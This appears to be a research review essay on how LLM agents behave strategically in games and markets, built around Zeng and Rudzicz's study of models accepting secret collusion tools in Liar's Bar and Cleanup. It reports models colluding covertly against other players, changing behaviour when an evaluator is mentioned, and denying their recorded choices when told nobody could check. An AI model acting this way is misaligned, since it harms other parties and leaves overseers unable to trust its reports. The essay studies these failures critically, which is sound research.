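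*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) provides evidence on both sides of this question. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that required pieces of information held by other copies. Sharing a piece cost nothing, and the prompt told every copy to maximise the group's total revenue. With perfect play, a group completes about 204 tasks. The group of OpenAI's o3 copies completed 34, while the group of copies of the weaker o3-mini completed 103.

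To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, both models completed more than 90% as many tasks as perfect play would. When the program made the requests and the models had to answer them, o3 completed 15% as many as perfect play and o3-mini 17%. Both models could use information, but they did badly when the group depended on them to supply it.

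o3's written thoughts seemed to explain its failure. In 39.3% of them, it mentioned withholding information, bargaining or putting its own tasks first, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one, it described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". The researchers then offered a bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of a completed task, and o3's output rose by 190.7% to 100 tasks. One would expect this increase if o3 had been treating information as something to trade.

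But o3-mini did almost as badly at supplying information, and only 0.1% of its thoughts contained such language. If its behaviour had the same cause, that cause didn't show in its stated reasons. It may also have had another cause, because o3-mini submitted only 61% of the tasks that it had the information to complete. The bonus is not conclusive evidence either, since it also signals that sharing is desirable. Telling o3 explicitly to send information when asked, without any payment, raised its output by 83%.

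Counting thoughts adds further uncertainty. The model wrote its thoughts in a field that the prompt asked it to fill in, and the researchers classified them with search patterns, which can misread thoughts for the same reasons that a phrase list can misread refusals. More importantly, o3's talk of leverage sounded strategic, but withholding information worked against the objective in its prompt, so strategic language alone doesn't meet the definition of strategic behaviour.

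A model's stated reasons are better evidence when changing them also changes its moves. Fish and colleagues rewound completed pricing runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with worries about a price war. Garra reports that the agents then set significantly higher prices. This shows that text in the notes can affect prices, but not that the original notes fully explained the agents' choices.

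### Setting the bar too high

A model that often refuses to play may still be strategic. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 games but, in the other 40, switches its move whenever the payoffs make another one better. Those 40 games are good evidence of strategy under the conditions in which it plays, though they can't show how it would have played the other 60. Refusing may also serve a goal, which matters most when refusal is the choice the researcher wants to study.

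Researchers can also hold models to a stricter standard than people. The ideal strategy in rock-paper-scissors ignores previous results, but in data collected by Zheng and colleagues, the next move depended on the previous result for 36 of 90 people and 63 of 126 model runs. If strategic play had to be perfect, many of the people would fail too. It would be just as unreasonable to require selfishness, because a player who values fairness can still anticipate what others will do.

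A claim about strategic behaviour also doesn't require proof of what happens inside the model. Keppo and colleagues point out that competition authorities can't verify whether executives keep prices high through careful reasoning or through habits learned from experience. The authorities act on conduct, and customers pay the higher price in either case. Researchers can apply the same standard to models if they claim only what they tested. Ten runs per condition can support the claim that the sellers charged more when both were patient. To claim that the model understands collusion, researchers would need evidence from disguised markets, unfamiliar rivals and prompts that don't mention patience.

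## What can be concluded when the refusal is itself the choice being studied?

In most game experiments a refusal is a missing move, but in some it is the choice being studied. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz offered models a secret advantage over the other players and counted how often they turned it down. The rules allowed models to decline the advantage and keep playing, but most almost never did. We can conclude from the count how often the models accepted, but not why.

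### Two games and an optional advantage

Four models play Liar's Bar, a card game in which each round has a target card, such as the king. A player puts one to three cards face down and claims that they are all targets, and only the next player may challenge the claim. The loser of a challenge fires a simulated revolver with one bullet in six chambers, and drops out if it goes off. Players earn points for catching bluffs, emptying their hand unchallenged and surviving.

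In Cleanup, four players move around a small grid and collect apples worth one point each. Pollution builds up in a river, and apples stop growing unless somebody cleans it. Players can also "zap" a neighbour, which freezes it for five steps.

The researchers offered two tools. A secret channel lets two players exchange private messages, and a secret hint tool gives two players private advice. In Liar's Bar, the hints tell the partners never to challenge each other. An offer worked as follows:

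1. The model reads a description of the tool and replies ACCEPT or REFUSE. The baseline description includes the sentence "This tool is unfair to other players."
2. If it accepts, it names a partner.
3. The partner receives a separate invitation, which it can also accept or refuse.
4. The tool starts working only if both accept.

Refusing carried no penalty. Four small models received 500 baseline offers of each tool, and eight larger ones received 100. The program counted failed calls and unreadable replies as refusals, so a model that declined to take part would look the same as one that turned down the tool. Unreadable replies did not exceed 5% for any model, too few to explain a refusal rate of 100%.

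Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer. When a model accepts none of 100 offers, the upper limit on its acceptance rate is about 3%. That limit applies only to the description of the tool used here, because the 100 offers differed only in the order of the possible partners.

Accepting a tool didn't always produce an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted every hint offer, but it named Claude as its partner 97% of the time and Claude always declined, so only 3% of the offers led to an alliance. A researcher who counted only alliances would have concluded that GPT-4.1 hardly ever colludes. The partner also responds to a different prompt from the one that offers the tool. The published invitation for the hint tool leaves out the word "unfair", asks the partner to promise never to challenge the other player,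 and says the alliance will ensure that its "source code survives".

### What the controls change

Zeng and Rudzicz then varied the instructions, the tool and the wording. The table gives acceptance rates for the five models with the most informative results. In the first four rows, the first number is for the channel and the second for the hints. In the last two, the numbers are for two harmless tools open to every player, one that analyses play and one that gives advice.

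| Offer | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-72B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, described as unfair | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Baseline, no instruction to maximise | 100% / 14% | 68% / 24% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Neutral wording | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 58% / 90% | 100% / 49% |
| Ethical concerns listed | 0% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 0% / 16% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
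| Fair tools, described as fair | 100% / 100% | 96% / 95% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Fair tools, neutral wording | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 37% |

The game rules normally told the models to maximise their survival and points. Removing that instruction eliminated most of GPT-4.1's hint acceptances, leaving a rate of 14%, but the model still accepted the channel every time. The models had a reason to accept even without the instruction, because the scoring rules stayed in the prompt and the offer still promised much higher scores.

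Of the two models that had refused everything at baseline, Qwen accepted the fair tools every time, so its baseline refusals were specific to unfair tools. Claude refused the fair tools too, so its baseline refusals may reflect a reluctance to take any tool offered in this way.

Both models accepted the secret tools under neutral wording. The neutral description doesn't mention unfairness or fighting other players, but it still explains that the channel is private and that the others don't know about it. Smaller changes had less effect. Both models still refused when the researchers left out the game designer, who supplies the tool in the baseline offer. When the researchers left out both the designer and the word "unfair", Qwen accepted the hints 86% of the time but still refused the channel, and Claude refused both. Because this version makes two changes, it doesn't isolate the effect of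 the word.

The neutral offer also gives the model less information. A model that would refuse to knowingly harm other players might still accept a tool because it failed to infer that the tool would harm them. Zeng and Rudzicz answer that anyone who wants a model to collude has no reason to label the tool unfair. That is a good reason to test neutral offers, but it doesn't show whether Claude ignored the harm or missed it. Comprehension questions about the tool's effect on the other players could help distinguish the two.

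### Was the acceptance voluntary?

Zeng and Rudzicz call the behaviour "voluntary collusion" because the tool was optional and refusing it carried no penalty. "Voluntary" is accurate in that sense, but it also suggests that the models wanted an unfair advantage. There are three simpler explanations: they followed the instruction to maximise, they agree to almost any offer, or they reacted to the wording.

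In the control without the instruction, Gemini and the seven downloadable models that had accepted the baseline offers kept accepting, and GPT-4.1 kept using the channel. These results weaken the first explanation for those cases. The control supports that explanation for GPT-4.1's hint acceptances and for most of DeepSeek-R1's.

Agreeableness is harder to rule out. The ten accepting models also took the fair tools at least 95% of the time, so their baseline answers don't show whether they wanted an advantage or would have accepted anything. When the researchers listed ethical concerns in the offer, seven of the ten accepted at most 16% of the time, so those seven don't agree to every offer. The other three, Mistral-7B and two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, still accepted between 55% and 100% of the time, and agreeableness remains a plausible explanation for them. Even the seven may have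 refused because the wording suggested they should, since the offer told them that they had "realised" the tool raised ethical concerns.

Models also have no general habit of saying yes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two labels and then as yes-or-no questions. In English, all five chose the second label more often when it was replaced with "no". Four also leaned towards "no" when the question was "Do you disagree?", where "no" means agreement. Judging a statement is quite different from accepting an offer, though, so this is only weak evidence about the tools.

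The last row of the table is Zeng and Rudzicz's best evidence against the charge of agreeableness. Under neutral wording, Qwen refused all the harmless tools but accepted the secret ones 58% and 90% of the time. Claude accepted the harmless tools 0% and 37% of the time and the secret ones 100% and 49%. Neutral wording therefore didn't make these two models accept everything. The comparison is imperfect because only the secret tools required the model to choose a partner. It also doesn't rule out agreeableness in the other six models in this test, which accepted every tool.

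The same row strengthens the third explanation. Qwen accepted every fair tool that came from the game designer with an assurance that it was fair, but no fair tool that it "noticed" in a pool of tools. The wording changed its answers about fair tools at least as much as its answers about secret ones.

Zeng and Rudzicz respond that the sensitivity to wording is the finding, because the tool's capabilities stayed the same. This supports their main conclusion that a model's refusal of a tool labelled unfair doesn't show that it would refuse the same tool under another description. But the argument applies to acceptances too. GPT-4.1 accepted both tools every time under the baseline wording and never when the offer listed ethical concerns, so neither rate alone describes its willingness to collude. The evidence of willingness to collude is stronger for seven models, including DeepSeek-R1, that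 accepted both tools every time under all four descriptions that didn't list ethical concerns.

Other ways of declining, such as leaving a conversation, also depend on how researchers offer the choice. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) let models leave by calling a tool, writing a set phrase or answering a question about whether they wanted to leave. In replays of real conversations, models left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the method. On a separate set of test prompts, a model's refusal rate did not predict how often it left. A researcher therefore can't use a model's general refusal rate to estimate how often it will decline a particular option.

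It is also debatable whether accepting was wrong. Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the desired response because the other players haven't agreed to the tool and can't detect it. But accepting could reasonably be defended on the grounds that bluffing is part of Liar's Bar and the game's own designer supplied the tool. Most models still accepted when the offer didn't mention the designer, so that detail wasn't necessary for them to accept. However, acceptance of the channel fell to 52% for GPT-4.1 and to zero for the small Qwen2.5-7B. The version without the designer also calls the tool unfair twice instead of once, which could also explain the drop.

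### Newer models and the mention of an evaluator

Zeng and Rudzicz later tested four newer models in Liar's Bar, with five versions of each prompt and ten offers per version.

| Model | Unfair offer (channel / hints) | Neutral offer (channel / hints) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% / 68% | 100% / 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% / 28% | 100% / 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

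These models refused unfair offers more often than most older models did, but neutral wording again raised acceptance wherever it was not already 100%. Opus 5 accepted every unfair channel and refused every unfair hint tool, so testing it with only one tool would have been misleading.

Claude Sonnet 5 refused every neutral offer once the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator, even when the prompt said the evaluator could not see its decision. Its refusals in the unobserved case can't be a simple response to being watched. Sonnet 5 may have been responding to the word "evaluator", or it may not have believed that its decision was hidden.

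The researchers also asked models that had accepted a secret tool whether they had done so. The models denied it in 72 of 456 reports, almost always when the prompt stated that the observer could not check the record. Sonnet 5 gave about 50 of these denials. It also denied accepting fair tools, so its denials don't show that it was hiding something it considered unfair. The two GPT models denied accepting secret tools but never fair ones, although this comparison rests on only 13 acceptances of fair tools. Researchers should therefore count the recorded choice rather than rely on the model's later account.

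### What the explanations add

Zeng and Rudzicz collected 40 explanations of refusals from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 40 explanations of acceptances from GPT-4.1, then searched them for phrases that signal particular themes. The unfairness came up in 87.5% of Claude's explanations and 90% of GPT-4.1's. Claude's explanations gave it as a reason to refuse, and 95% of them described the tool as undermining or violating the game. All of GPT-4.1's explanations cited winning or survival, and a quarter added that other players might get the same tool later.

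The explanations rule out the possibility that GPT-4.1 accepted because it had overlooked the word "unfair" in the offer, but they don't establish that it weighed fairness against winning. Zeng and Rudzicz treat the explanations as a description of what the models write, not as direct evidence of how they decide. They also warn that their search patterns miss paraphrases. The patterns can also overcount, since a model that merely repeats the word "unfair" from the offer is counted as acknowledging the unfairness.

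Claude's choices are another reason for caution. It cited fairness when explaining its refusals, yet it also refused tools that every player could use, so fairness can't be the whole reason unless Claude doubted the description of those tools. Without the instruction to maximise, GPT-4.1 mentioned fairness in all 18 of the refusals it explained. It had also usually mentioned unfairness when it accepted under the instruction, so the instruction changed its decision much more than its awareness of the issue.

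Research on pricing agents supports the same caution. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) found no relationship between how much nine models colluded and how faithfully their written reasoning reflected their behaviour. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intent accurately but misrepresented how it reached its prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) likewise uses agents' written plans only as description.

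### What behaviour after acceptance adds

Accepting the tool doesn't affect the other players until the model uses it. Zeng and Rudzicz studied tool use with the four small models, all of which had accepted every baseline offer. In Liar's Bar, two allies with the secret channel saw their challenge rate fall from 98% to 31% and their average score rise from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. Without a tool, the same pair's behaviour and scores barely changed over the same stretch of games. About 80% of the allies' messages revealed their cards, and 74% contained a promise not to challenge.

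Zeng and Rudzicz write that no prompt requested these promises. However, the invitation to the hint tool includes a request for exactly that promise, and they report using the same template for the channel. The invited partner may therefore have been keeping a promise requested in the prompt. The hint tool's advice also includes a rule against challenges between allies, so obeying it is following an instruction.

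Unlike acceptance rates, the scores also show who gained and who lost. In Liar's Bar, the allies gained, while the other players' average score rose only from 3.0 to 3.1. In Cleanup, the allies with the channel did not gain significantly, but the other players' average score fell from 5.5 to 0.3.

What agents say can also differ from what they do. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two agents in a cooperative team a secret channel without asking whether they wanted it. The pair did better relative to the rest of the team with the channel than without it for 11 of 19 models, which is close to what chance would produce if the channel had no effect. A model judge rated the messages as clearly more collusive for only 2 models. Some agents also planned in their messages to collude, but then often chose actions that didn't carry out the plan.

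*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) measured collusion from prices, profits and written plans rather than from an accept-or-refuse choice. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller 80 dollars and was worth 100 dollars to a buyer, so the competitive price was 90 dollars. In the standard version, sellers could message one another. The researchers also ran sessions without messages, with an overseer who punished collusion, and with a warning from the chief executive to keep profit margins high.

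| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and executive's warning | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and warning | $96.16 | $450 |

When sellers could exchange messages, they urged one another to hold firm, and their asking prices became higher and more alike. A model judge that read only their private plans also found more coordination. Together, these three signs are better evidence of collusion than accepting a channel would be. The sellers earned less on average with messages than without, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. If most trades took place near the average price, the totals imply about 43 sales with messages and 79 without.

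The study can't show whether the sellers would have turned the channel down, because nobody gave them that choice. High prices can also arise without coordination. The executive threatened to decommission sellers that failed to keep healthy margins, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that this threat alone could lead a seller to refuse to lower its price.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test whether sellers punish cheating, which separates a cartel from prices that happen to be high. They copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compare the rival's next prices in the two versions. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut also drops to 1.63 in the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original. An ordinary profit-seeking rival would follow part of a cut anyway, so only a larger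 response counts as punishment. Of nine models that set prices with only a prompt and no further training, only one punished the cut.

A similar test would suit Liar's Bar. A researcher could copy a game between two allies, force one to challenge the other, and see whether the betrayed partner starts challenging in return. Retaliation would mean that the alliance depends on how each partner behaves. If the betrayed partner kept its promise whatever happened, it would be following a fixed rule, possibly the one in the invitation.
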